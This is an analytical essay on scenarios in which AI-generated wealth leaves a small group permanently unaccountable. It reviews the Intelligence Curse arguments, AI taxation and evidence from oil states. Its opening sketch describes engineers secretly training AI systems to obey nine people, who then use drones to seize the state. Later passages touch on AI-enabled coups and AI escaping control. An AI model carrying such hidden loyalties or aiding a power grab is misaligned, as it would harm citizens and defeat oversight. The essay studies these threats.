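# Scenarios of gradual elite entrenchment through AI wealth

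## What gradual entrenchment means, and why states have needed their citizens

Gradual entrenchment is a scenario in which advanced AI leaves a small group of people in lasting control of a country without a coup. Economists, AI researchers and essayists have written versions of it since about 2022. In most of them, machines take over paid work, income goes to the machines' owners, and governments lose their practical reasons to look after people who no longer produce anything. Two invented sketches of the same country show how this differs from a seizure of power.

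In one scenario, the president and the head of the largest AI company reach a private agreement in March. The company's systems already fly the army's drones and run most of the interior ministry, and a few engineers have secretly trained them to obey nine people ahead of anyone else. One night in April, the drones surround parliament, the supreme court and the state broadcaster. Some generals refuse to go along, but this makes no difference because the drones can operate without them. By mid-May, the nine govern by decree.

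In the other, the same nine people break no law. Over fifteen years, companies replace nearly all their staff with AI systems and robots, and the nine, who bought early, end up owning most of the data centres and power plants that these run on. Most people no longer earn wages. Parliament taxes the AI companies and pays every adult a generous monthly grant, and elections still take place every four years. In the fifteenth year, a party wins on a promise to break up the nine owners' holdings. The owners reply that any reorganisation would force them to temporarily suspend services, including the tax office, the hospitals and the police. The new government drops the promise within a month. Voters can still replace the cabinet, but that gradually stopped mattering, and nobody can say exactly when.

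The April coup is a *sudden seizure*, in which a small group quickly takes control of a state by force, deception or an open breach of the constitution. The fifteen-year version is *gradual entrenchment*, in which a small group becomes permanently unaccountable through wealth and others' dependence on it, by steps that are mostly legal and with no single moment of takeover. Permanence is hard to establish, because someone living in the fifteenth year could see that the owners had prevailed so far but not whether they always would. Writers on the long-term future call a state of affairs *lock-in* when those living under it can no longer change it, so a claim of lock-in is always partly a forecast.

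Both sketches assume very capable AI, usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people do. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago that comes up often below, uses a similar definition. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still cost more than they do, so the slow version also needs *labour-replacing AI*: AI and robots that do nearly all paid tasks better or more cheaply than people, so that most human work loses its market value. The nine own *AI capital*, which is the chips, data centres, models, robots and energy supply that do the work, together with the financial claims on them.

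The AI systems in both sketches also do what their controllers want. *Alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, is the central technical problem of AI safety. Solving it would prevent neither outcome, because the systems would be pursuing the goals of the nine.

The *labour share* tracks how far a country has moved towards the second sketch. It is the part of national income that people receive for work; the rest goes to owners of capital and land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the American labour share at around 60% and calls it remarkably stable for over a century. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) cites research that finds the labour share falling. Both can be roughly right, since a drop of a few percentage points over some decades is large in labour economics but very small compared with the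 drop towards zero that labour-replacing AI would mean.

### What states have needed from ordinary people

Elections are the obvious reason the government in the second sketch looked after its citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think its dependence on them may matter even more. In their account, which draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly and the political scientist Margaret Levi, states could not function without their citizens' taxes, labour, service and consent, so rulers who governed badly faced consequences even where nobody voted.

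Tax revenue is the plainest selfish reason for a state to need its citizens. Drago cites figures for 2022 in which corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich states) and 6.5% in the United States. Much of the rest comes from taxes on wages and household spending and from payroll contributions. The government therefore earns more when its citizens earn more, which gives it a reason to build schools and keep the courts honest whether or not it cares about them. Labour-replacing AI could remove that reason by shifting the tax base from wages to the profits of AI companies. Most writers on entrenchment compare this situation to that of rentier states, the political science term for countries that live mainly on income from a resource such as oil.

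The shift would not happen by itself, though. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit. One employs a thousand workers, so the government collects corporate tax, payroll tax and the workers' income tax. The other employs nobody and owes only corporate tax. Under the current tax code, a government would therefore lose revenue as automation spread. It would have to find a way to tax AI capital before it could stop depending on its workers, and legislators would presumably set the terms of that tax while workers still had some political influence.

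States also need people to grow food, run the power grid and staff factories. Countries that wanted to compete needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in schooling and the rule of law and democracy followed about two generations later. But the Soviet Union also schooled its people and remained a dictatorship for some seventy years, so the need for skilled workers seems to explain why states pay for schools better than why they grant rights. If AI does the work, people can no longer stop it with a general strike.

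States also need citizens to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains a ruler. First, the security forces come from the population, so if a government harms the population too much, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, individuals have discretion, so a conscript can decline to fire and an official can deliberately lose a file. Even totalitarian states have had to find people willing to staff the secret police. Autonomous weapons and automated offices could carry out orders that people would have refused. Losing these restraints matters in both sketches, including for the generals in the first.

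Finally, states have needed their citizens' consent, which people give by voting and can withdraw by revolting. Most people also pay their taxes and obey most laws without being forced to, and a government that lost this goodwill would need far more police. AI could let a state watch everyone closely enough to stop unrest before it starts, while elections continued but gave voters less and less power.

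Much depends on whether the vote alone can protect citizens whom the state does not need. The treatment of pensioners suggests that it can, at least for a time. Retired people mostly do no paid work, pay little tax on wages and do not serve in armies, yet democratic governments treat them rather well, in part because they turn out to vote. But pensioners live in countries where most other adults still work, and their claim rests partly on decades of contributions. No country has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people it did not need. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that the effect of states' dependence on their citizens is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is fair, but it also means that nobody has tested their claim directly. The historical evidence shows what happened when states needed people more or somewhat less, but includes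 no case where they did not need them at all.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford, uses the economic theory of incomplete contracts to explain why being needed gives people power. No contract can settle every question in advance, and when an unsettled question comes up, bargaining power lies with whoever controls an asset the business cannot do without. Historically, one such asset was the know-how in people's heads. Workers cannot sign over what they know, and no single person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business, so know-how stayed spread among many people, along with much of the bargaining power it gave them. Once software holds the same knowledge, a company can own, copy and sell it, and that power can become concentrated.

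Brynjolfsson thinks how far this goes depends on what kind of machines people build. His title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Machines that imitate people replace them, while machines that extend what people can do make their work more valuable. An employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and airlines hired more pilots after jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further. He thinks the second kind of machine has mattered more for most of the past two centuries, citing as evidence that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820.

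Brynjolfsson grants that a fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but he worries that people living on their share would have almost nothing to bargain with if someone later decided to cut it. The trap is the stable outcome in which those without power have no way left to improve their position. He cites free trade as a warning. Economists had proposed compensating the workers who lost from it out of the overall gains, but in his telling the winners gained power and went back on the deal.

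Brynjolfsson wants to remove the incentives that favour replacing people over equipping them, without slowing the technology down. His clearest target is the American tax code, which in 2021 had a top federal rate of 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. Removing these incentives would help as long as people have something to add. He takes comfort from a 2018 study of 950 occupations, in which he and two co-authors found none where machine learning could do every task. But that study predates the current language models, and AGI as Drago defines it would leave few jobs to equip anyone for. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that don't, so a company that chose to keep its people might not survive for long. These objections weaken Brynjolfsson's remedy more than his account of bargaining power.

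### Unequal incomes, frozen ranks, unaccountable rulers

People who argue about AI and wealth often conflate greater income inequality, ranks that no longer change, and rulers who answer to nobody, but a society can have one without the others.

Incomes can grow more unequal while elections still change who governs. Brynjolfsson notes that over the forty years before his essay, the number of millionaires and billionaires grew while the average real wage of Americans with only a high-school education fell. Over the same period, American voters changed the party in the White House five times. Brynjolfsson expects concentrated wealth to lead to concentrated political power, and the amount of lobbying supports him. But that makes inequality a possible cause of unaccountable rule, and anyone who claims such rule will follow still has to show how inequality would lead to it.

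Frozen wealth ranks are different from entrenchment. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post responding to an essay by Rudolf Laine, describes how they could arise. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can rise by working. If everyone also has equally good AI advice on investing, every fortune grows at the same rate. At 20% a year, a person who began with a million dollars has about 6.2 million after ten years, and a neighbour who began with a thousand has about 6,200. The first person still has a thousand times as much as the second. Many people would find such a society stifling, but its courts could still rule against the richest family, and its voters could still raise that family's taxes.

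Only unaccountable rule counts as gradual entrenchment, and it can occur even when ordinary people have equal incomes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that distributes the wealth AI generates fixes the income problem but also gains leverage over everyone who receives the money. In the second sketch, every adult gets the same comfortable grant, and incomes among everyone except the nine are among the most equal in the world.

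### How the idea developed

Brynjolfsson's essay appeared in the journal *Dædalus* in spring 2022. Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), argued on 28 December in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that labour-replacing AI would weaken society's incentives to care about people and entrench those who already held power. In January 2025 Drago took up the argument and used the term *intelligence curse* for the way states and companies that earn their income from AI lose the incentive to invest in people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published the same month, describes a similar slide that nobody plots and that may leave power with AI systems rather than any human group. Laine then turned the idea into a story, *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), which he published in three parts on his blog and as a single piece on 17 February. In April 2025 Drago and Laine reworked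 their essays into a joint series, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, and the research organisation Forethought (2025) published a report on how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. Forethought also examined how power could concentrate without a coup that year, in pieces titled "Is Gradual Disempowerment Inevitable?" and "Checks, Balances, and Power Concentration", and work on that question has continued in 2026.

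## The Intelligence Curse: how states and companies could lose their reason to invest in people

Drago and Laine's joint series merges two earlier essays that disagreed about how badly ordinary people would fare. In December 2024, Laine assumed that governments would introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, so nobody would starve. He worried that society would become permanently static. A month later, Drago expected a few extraordinarily rich owners and mass poverty for everyone else. The joint version no longer takes a basic income for granted and leaves room for both futures. Its authors do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

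1. AI and robots will do nearly all paid tasks better or more cheaply than people.
2. Competition will make companies replace their staff with these systems.
3. Money will then buy almost any kind of work, and people who start without money will have few ways left to gain power.
4. States and companies invest in ordinary people mainly because those people bring in revenue or influence who holds power.
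5. People who no longer work will bring in little revenue and have little influence.
6. In the long run, states and companies do what their incentives reward, because the ones that don't lose out to the ones that do.

If all six premises hold, by default states and companies will stop investing in most people, who will lose their power and perhaps their livelihoods. Drago and Laine deny that this is inevitable, and they propose remedies in a long chapter of the series.

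*The Intelligence Curse* largely assumes its first premise. It cites AI's rapid gains on coding and science tests, and AI companies' stated aim of building AGI. But test results don't show what it would cost to run such systems across a whole economy, and the paper concedes that capable robots look further off than AGI. Drago's January essay was bolder, putting the chance of AGI within twenty years at over 90% and expecting lock-in one to five years after AI became better and cheaper than people at most work. *The Intelligence Curse* does argue for the other five premises, some much more fully than others.

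### Pyramid replacement

Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers whom earlier machines only helped. They explain why with a hypothetical chief executive who buys laptops for her analysts in the 2000s, because a laptop makes an analyst more productive and is useless without one. In 2030, an AI company offers her a system that does any junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee, and works better when nobody interrupts it. She may like her employees, but if she keeps them, a competitor that dismisses its staff will undercut her.

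Large office-based companies have many junior employees and few senior ones. Every year they hire graduates, give them the simplest tasks and promote some as people higher up leave. Drago and Laine expect automation to start with these junior jobs and move up, a process they call *pyramid replacement*. At first, a company hires fewer graduates but dismisses nobody. In the second stage, as AI systems improve, it stops hiring graduates and cuts hiring one level up. In the third, it uses a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to lay off its remaining entry-level staff, and starts cutting some managers' jobs too. By the fourth stage, AI fills almost every role, and in the fifth only the top executives remain, directing a huge number of AI agents. Finally, the boards of a few companies decide that AI would do the executives' jobs better too.

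*The Intelligence Curse* calls this last stage its most speculative. It suggests that taste, local knowledge and long-range planning could keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. It also lists many things that could slow the earlier stages, including regulation, unions, sceptical managers, high running costs and weak competition. Small businesses and manual trades would follow a different course, because they hire differently and automating them would depend more on robots.

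Workers can also resist while employers still need them. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* gives two American examples. Striking dockworkers failed to win a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries but got protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after a strike of nearly five months. Such deals give workers more time, but only in particular trades.

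Pyramid replacement is one of the better-argued parts of the series, because Drago and Laine explain why each company would act as they predict and what might stop it. Their argument does not show that people would run out of work. Companies have replaced staff with machines for two centuries, and most of the displaced workers, or at least their children, found other jobs. This time would be different only if AI could also do the new jobs, which is the first premise again. Drago and Laine support that premise with economic models in which full automation makes wages collapse, but those models also depend on assumptions.

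### Why money would buy more than it does now

Rich people can easily buy factories and software, but they struggle to buy talent. Drago and Laine say this is because outstanding people are rare and often care more about their work than about money, and because employers who lack their skills have trouble recognising them. In his December essay, Laine gives the example of the rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it by a wide margin.

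Labour-replacing AI would remove most of these obstacles. Once someone has built an AI that does brilliant research, anyone who can afford the chips can run copies of it, without picking one unproven person out of thousands. Competition among identical copies would push down the price of their work. An AI mathematician would also do work that a great human mathematician might refuse, such as checking routine software all day.

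Drago and Laine say that customers can buy an AI's services only within the bounds of its training, a qualification that deserves more attention than they give it. The company that trains the model can therefore decide which services customers can buy, and it might keep its best system for itself. If so, control of the leading models would matter more than wealth in general. The argument also concerns owners as a group, because if every billionaire can copy the same AI researcher, none of them gains an edge over the others. One commenter on Laine's essay expected value to move to whatever remained scarce, which could break up existing fortunes.

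### How outsiders rise

Drago and Laine examine the main ways people who start with no money or connections sometimes gain power through exceptional work. In business, AI currently helps because a small team can do more without hiring anyone. Once AI can run a company by itself, though, an investment fund could launch hundreds of start-ups without looking for human founders. In science, they think human achievement could end within a few years, at least in fields where a correct answer is easy to verify.

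Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek had great influence partly because few people could produce a persuasive worldview. Drago and Laine suspect that no human thinker would stand out among a flood of AI-written ideologies. They also say that nobody has risen to great power through military success since Napoleon, because a modern army needs an enormous industrial base. They allow for two exceptions, neither of which they welcome: a coup that AI makes easier, and a rebel commander who wins with cheap drones.

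Drago and Laine think AI would affect politics least. Most voters probably want human politicians, and politicians make the rules about what AI may do. Cheaper campaigning might even help newcomers, unless they can't afford the best AI. Drago and Laine still conclude that people without capital would find it far harder to gain power of any kind.

That conclusion fits business and science better than government. An outsider who wins an election can tax the people who own everything, and gradual entrenchment can happen only if this stops working. "The Intelligence Curse" therefore predicts that AI will do the least damage to the political route, which matters most in determining whether a small group becomes unaccountable. It needs a separate argument about why governments look after people to explain how a static economy could lead to unaccountable rulers.

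### Two reasons to look after people

*The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons why states, companies and other large organisations care about ordinary people. People offer a return on investment, and they affect whether those in charge stay in charge. Technology companies have offered their programmers free meals and laundry because losing a programmer would cost far more. For states, the return is the extra tax that productive citizens pay.

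Suppose a school place costs the state 100,000 dollars and adds 400,000 dollars to the pupil's lifetime earnings. At a 30% tax rate, the treasury gets back 120,000 dollars, a profit of 20,000. If automation cuts the added earnings to 40,000 dollars, the treasury gets back only 12,000 and loses 88,000. The government would then have no financial reason to fund the school, and would do so only to win votes, out of fear of unrest, or out of goodwill.

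The treasury breaks even when the tax on added earnings equals the cost, which here requires about 333,000 dollars in added earnings. If added earnings fell by one-sixth from the level in the example, the profit would disappear, long before work did. The example also ignores discounting, which values money less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 120,000 dollars received thirty years later would be worth only about 49,000 dollars today, so the treasury would lose money on the school even without AI. These invented figures don't show whether real schools pay for themselves. But any government that already funds schools at a loss must have other reasons for doing so, and AI might not remove those.

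Drago and Laine say less about why people would also lose their influence over who holds power. Their case is strongest for dictatorships, where rulers look after people mainly because they fear revolt. They expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove most of that fear, so a dictator who had bought off the population could go back to repression.

In a democracy, people can vote whether or not they work. Drago wrote in his January essay that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out of the curse. A commenter replied that democracy depends on the economic and military importance of ordinary people and would not survive its loss. *The Intelligence Curse* briefly relies on the commenter's idea, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' account of why states need their citizens.

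This explains strikes and revolutions better than it explains elections. A defeated government usually leaves office because officials, judges and soldiers expect it to, and few of them consider the voters' economic value. Those expectations might weaken if AI replaced the officials and soldiers, but showing that would take a further argument. Of the claims needed to show that gradual entrenchment could happen in a democracy, this one has the least argument behind it.

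### From Norway to extinction

In the best outcome Drago and Laine imagine, a country would resemble Norway but be much richer, more unequal and almost completely static. Everyone would live well because the proceeds of AI would reach everyone, as oil money does in Norway. But people without much capital could no longer affect the wider world, and their ambitions would shrink to small contests within their own social circle. A family might be powerful because an uncle once worked on OpenAI's technical staff.

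In a worse outcome, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy with almost unlimited power, and a family's rank depends on how much capital it held when AI replaced labour. The underclass might accept this. *The Intelligence Curse* claims that most people under feudalism accepted their place, and AI could make propaganda far more persuasive. In the worst outcome, humanity dies out after a long period in which companies and states put AI's growth ahead of human welfare.

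Only the aristocracy clearly counts as gradual entrenchment. Extinction would leave no elite, and in the static Norway, courts and voters might still hold the rich to account. Laine acknowledged in the December essay that the rich would not necessarily gain more power over people where liberal institutions stayed strong, but the same passage in the joint series omits this qualification. The Norwegian outcome also doesn't fit well with the rest of the argument, because a state that shares its AI wealth with people it doesn't need has avoided the curse.

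### Could voters tax the owners?

The obvious way to reach the Norwegian outcome is to tax AI. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) suggest that governments rely mainly on taxes on what people buy while AI is displacing workers. Later, AI systems might produce so much for their own use that human spending becomes too small a tax base, and the government would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to managing a harvest, because whatever the government takes for people now can't keep growing. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which the paper puts at about 4%. The tax would therefore provide money for schools and grants, provided voters could still make the government collect it.

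*The Intelligence Curse* argues that competition between states could deter them from taxing AI companies to fund a basic income. The tax would leave a state's companies less to spend on better AI, and the state could fall behind others that didn't impose one.

How far a generous state falls behind depends on how much it spends on its people. Suppose an economy grows in proportion to the share of its output that it reinvests, and a state that reinvests everything grows by 20% a year. A neighbour that spends 1% of its output on its people grows by 19.8%, and after fifty years its economy is about 8% smaller than the first state's. If the neighbour instead spends 20%, it grows by 16% and ends up with less than a fifth of the first state's output, which is a far greater competitive disadvantage.

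If AI made countries rich enough, a comfortable life for everyone might cost closer to 1% of their resources than 20%. Laine calculates in a December essay that after sixteen doublings of American billionaires' wealth, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of 500,000 dollars. The reply in the joint series is that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, so people with no power should worry about how long any such arrangement will last. That worry is fair, and much the same as Brynjolfsson's, but it concerns insecurity and does little to support Drago's original prediction of mass poverty.

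One response is to pass the taxes early. *Position* (2026) defends a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and urges governments to adopt it before they lose the incentive to do so. Its version of the argument is cruder than Drago and Laine's, and it wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Its point about timing is sound, though a later government that no longer had to fear voters could repeal the tax. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to the series that shares much of its alarm, calls for citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen people deliberate on policy.

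Taxing AI could also make the government more dependent on the companies that pay. Dorrell warns that a state that relies on the surplus of a few large technology companies might listen more to them and less to the public.

### Customers and human teachers

Companies also need customers, and people without wages buy very little. Each company gains by replacing its own staff but would prefer that other companies keep paying theirs. If all of them automate, they might ruin the market they sell to.

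*The Intelligence Curse* accepts that most companies that sell to the public would fade away, but argues that the economy would continue. Production could serve owners and states instead. A mine could sell ore to a robot factory, the factory could sell robots to a power company, and the power company could supply the data centres that run the mine. Someone would still have to want what the economy ultimately produces, but that could be a billionaire who wants to settle Mars or a government that wants more territory. Very rich people might also spend without limit on their own pleasure or safety.

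This seems right as economics, since an economy needs spending but not many spenders, but it neglects the transition. Supermarkets and carmakers would start losing sales while they still had money and lobbyists, and they would have a strong commercial reason to demand a basic income for their customers. It is unclear whether they would have more influence than the AI companies that had to pay for it, but business would not be united against redistribution.

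Another objection is that people will always want other people to do certain jobs. Dorrell reports that the economist Daniel Susskind thinks societies might choose to limit automation. People may prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists, and in medicine or politics they may feel morally obliged to keep a person involved. Susskind accepts that these preferences and moral limits could change as AI improves.

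*The Intelligence Curse* agrees that most parents would want a human teacher, but argues that the funding would disappear. Parents without wages cannot pay the teacher, and a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to. The series makes the same argument about anything else that makes people more productive or depends on their spare income.

That refutes the idea that demand alone would protect these jobs. But it also depends on the state having stopped responding to voters, which is the point in dispute. If voters can still get schools funded, teachers keep their jobs. If they can get a basic income, they can pay one another for lessons, care and live music, and some kind of human economy survives. So this objection, like the one about customers, depends on whether people can still influence the state by voting once their work has little economic value.

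Economists would add the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Drago's January essay mentions a 1,500-word reply to it that he cut for length. In the series, he and Laine rely instead on models of falling wages. The principle does not rule out those models or guarantee that people would earn enough to live on.

### Motives besides revenue

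*The Intelligence Curse* denies that powerful actors care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". One commenter on the January essay thought this was plainly false of individuals, since a legislator would not normally accept 400 dollars to kill a person who pays no taxes and doesn't vote. The United States also locked down during the Covid pandemic, largely protecting old people, when letting the virus spread might have kept more businesses open and paying tax.

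Others replied that people do harm more easily at a distance and that legislators regularly pass harmful laws without being troubled by it. One cited the expanded child tax credit of 2021, which by this commenter's figures lifted 3.7 million American children out of poverty. Congress let it lapse, and child poverty jumped the following year. This is good evidence against relying on goodwill. It also complicates Drago and Laine's argument, because those children were future workers and taxpayers, so Congress had the financial incentive that the series describes and still declined to invest in them.

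Elsewhere in the series, Drago and Laine give a broader account of why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. They credit incentives, the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, and the wealth that made it possible to help the poor. AI would remove the incentives but increase the wealth, and they expect its effect on ideas to be complicated.

"The Intelligence Curse" argues that incentives shape societies in the long run, even if culture and institutions resist for a while. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that values change with technology. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, whereas industrial states did better with educated workers and freer markets. It also draws on a theory by MacInnes and co-authors that states must adopt whatever structures let them compete. In the Bronze Age, metal for weapons was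 scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate both the battlefield and the rest of society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

An army of drones owned by a few people would look more like the chariots, and the comparison helps explain how technology could reverse the gains of the industrial era. But the historical changes took centuries and happened largely through conquest or pressure on states to imitate stronger rivals. They don't show that a rich democracy with no urgent military threat would abandon its people within a few decades.

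### Would the incentives have time to work?

When Drago and Laine announced the series on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that they placed too much weight on weak, slow economic effects. The commenter thought that if people lost control for some reason other than misaligned AI, the cause was more likely to be coups, propaganda or lobbying that used AI. Drago and Laine granted that selection among states is often slow, but they gave three reasons to expect it to speed up. Faster technological change gives competition more changes to select from. Crises can bring on changes that have been building up for years, as the world wars did. And leaders who foresee where competition is heading can act before it forces them to.

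The commenter replied that all of this would help coups and propaganda at least as much. That is a good reason to worry about coups first, but not to ignore incentives, because the two dangers are connected. The authors pointed out that coups and lobbying both become easier once the public has no economic role. Generals would face fewer obstacles if they didn't need soldiers, as would lobbyists if there were no unions to oppose them.

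Another commenter found the scenario implausible. AI that could do every job in the economy could also make weapons, the commenter argued, so it was unlikely to stay harmless and under its owners' control while society slowly became static. Laine replied that he and Drago expect AI to keep improving and do worry about dangerous systems, but that smarter AI would not in itself bring jobs back. He described the intelligence curse as a class of concerns that could matter in many different scenarios.

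The intelligence curse could matter only if the existing economic and geopolitical order roughly holds, at least for a while, as AI takes over human work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *replacement doctrine* for the view that AI will take over some or most human tasks without overturning that order. If one state gained overwhelming military superiority, it would no longer need to cut spending on its people to keep up with other states. If AI escaped human control, its owners would be as powerless as everyone else. Drago and Laine expect power to stay divided among several actors and AI to arrive more slowly than in the fastest forecasts. Nobody knows whether such a period would last long enough for the incentives to take effect.

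Some commenters also doubted the comparison with oil. An oil field keeps much of its value if its owner does nothing, but an AI company that stops spending on better models soon falls behind, so it may never be able to stop reinvesting its earnings. This might be no better for ordinary people, since a company that had to spend everything on keeping up would have nothing left for them. Drago told another critic that he was comparing incentives and did not claim that AI would literally behave like a resource.

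The LessWrong commenter who found the frozen society implausible also rejected the standard account of the resource curse. The commenter argued that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in too many ways for their institutions to explain why one prospered and the other did not. Drago and Laine replied by citing political scientists who trace the curse to the incentives that resource revenue creates. If those political scientists are wrong, the series loses its main real-world evidence of how governments behave when they do not need their people's taxes.

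## Oil-rich states as a test of the intelligence curse

Some governments already collect little tax from their people's work. According to Drago and Laine, oil supplies about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia. Much of that money is what economists call *rent*, the income from owning something scarce, minus the cost of producing it. A barrel that costs $10 to pump and sells for $70 yields $60 in rent, which the ruler can collect even if the population is uneducated. If Drago and Laine are right about incentives, such states should already treat their people worse than other states do.

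Hussein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a volume they edited in 1987. In most countries, people pay tax and expect some say in how the government spends it. According to rentier state theory, rulers of oil-rich states instead tax people lightly and give them schooling, healthcare and often a government job, and in return the people stay out of politics.

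Researchers who model rulers' behaviour mathematically predict nearly the opposite. In their models, a ruler with oil gains little from funding schools and clinics, because the government doesn't depend on taxes from healthy, educated workers. Educated people may also be better at organising a revolt. So the ruler spends as little on the population as possible and shares the oil money with a small circle. Ordinary people have little political power under either prediction, but their living conditions are very different. Laine's and Drago's first essays differed in much the same way.

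### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two countries that fit the two predictions. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a ruler who took power that decade and was still ruling in 2010. Under Sultan Qaboos, Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, but most people stayed very poor, and President Teodoro Obiang's circle kept the oil money.

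Child mortality normally counts deaths before the fifth birthday and infant mortality only those before the first, so using the same measure for both countries would make the gap in 2010 even wider. A bigger problem with the comparison is that Oman had oil money for nearly the whole period, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. That gave Equatorial Guinea perhaps fifteen years to spend oil money on clinics, compared with Oman's forty. Oman's head start probably explains part of the contrast, though it doesn't excuse Equatorial Guinea for having an infant death rate above the sub-Saharan African average despite so much income.

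Oman's own history makes a cleaner comparison, because the country had oil money for several years before its government did much with it. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, ruled at the time, and his 1968 budget gave 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He reasoned much as a ruler does in the mathematical models, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

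Rebels had been fighting Said in the southern region of Dhofar since 1965. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to take over the whole country, and the next year a second group began organising young people elsewhere in Oman. In July 1970, after the second group attacked the army, Qaboos deposed Said, his father, with British support. Within days he ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. There was enough oil money to pay for more military spending too, and by 1976 the army had defeated the rebels.

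Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers with oil keep most of the money for themselves unless they fear an organised mass movement seeking to take over the central government. Generous public services can draw ordinary people away from such a movement. They do much less to win over separatists, and a ruler can pay off palace rivals individually. A ruler without oil may face the same threat but will struggle to pay for both soldiers and schools.

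Oman doesn't fit the rule perfectly. Said faced the same rebels for five years without changing his policies, so reform took a new ruler as well as a threat. Britain also had unusual influence, and its diplomats had complained for years about Said's refusal to build hospitals. Eibl and Hertog accept that this makes Oman a special case, but they found that other Arabian monarchies also expanded welfare in response to revolutionary movements, some without a colonial power present or a palace coup.

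Eibl and Hertog then tested the rule across countries worldwide, using expert ratings of how serious a threat each country's anti-government movements posed. For every oil-rich state that came under serious threat, they used countries with similar earlier trends to estimate how its health and education would have developed without the threat. Over the fifteen years after a movement aimed at the central government appeared, access to healthcare and schooling became more equal than estimated, and secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements produced no consistent improvement, and neither did threats of any kind in countries with little oil. When they separated the movements by ideology, the effect appeared only for left-wing ones, although there were few others to study.

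This supports part of the intelligence curse argument. Drago and Laine say states have two reasons to look after people, their revenue and their influence over who holds power. In these oil states, that influence seems to have motivated rulers without much help from revenue. Eibl and Hertog did not test the other part of the argument, that oil rulers who feel safe treat their people worse than rulers without oil do. They expect it to be true, but they base this on the mathematical models and on cases like Equatorial Guinea.

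Oman also bears on whether a ruler would take the benefits back once the danger had passed, as Drago and Laine fear. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government went on providing generous services for decades. Eibl and Hertog argue that this is because cutting a popular programme gives opponents something to rally around. If so, people in oil states have some protection, but they would have much less under a government that could use AI to stop protests before they formed.

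### Does oil keep dictators in power?

In oil-rich states, political accountability seems to have fared worse than living standards. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that made their first major resource discoveries after 1950. Their incomes rose and stayed higher, education improved and infant mortality fell, but their democratic institutions weakened. This outcome is closer to Laine's comfortable, static society than to Drago's mass poverty.

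Most earlier studies found that resource-rich countries did worse on health and education too. Eibl and Hertog point out that many of these studies are flawed because they compare countries with the same income per person. Suppose oil doubles a poor country's income and the government spends a little of the money on clinics. The country's children will be healthier than before but probably less healthy than children in a country that reached the same income through industry, so this comparison would make the oil look harmful.

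Michael Ross's 2001 article "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" strongly influenced the modern statistical debate about democracy. Ross argued that oil does hinder democracy, partly because oil money lets a ruler cut taxes and buy support. In a 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. The evidence was weaker for other minerals.

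The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. Countries with a lot of oil may differ from other countries in ways that no dataset captures, such as how their states formed, and those differences might explain both the oil industry and the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over a long period, in some cases going back to 1800. They plotted resource income against democracy scores for 53 resource-reliant countries. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in 8 of them, improved in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26. Their statistical models, which covered up to 163 countries, also showed no sign of a curse.

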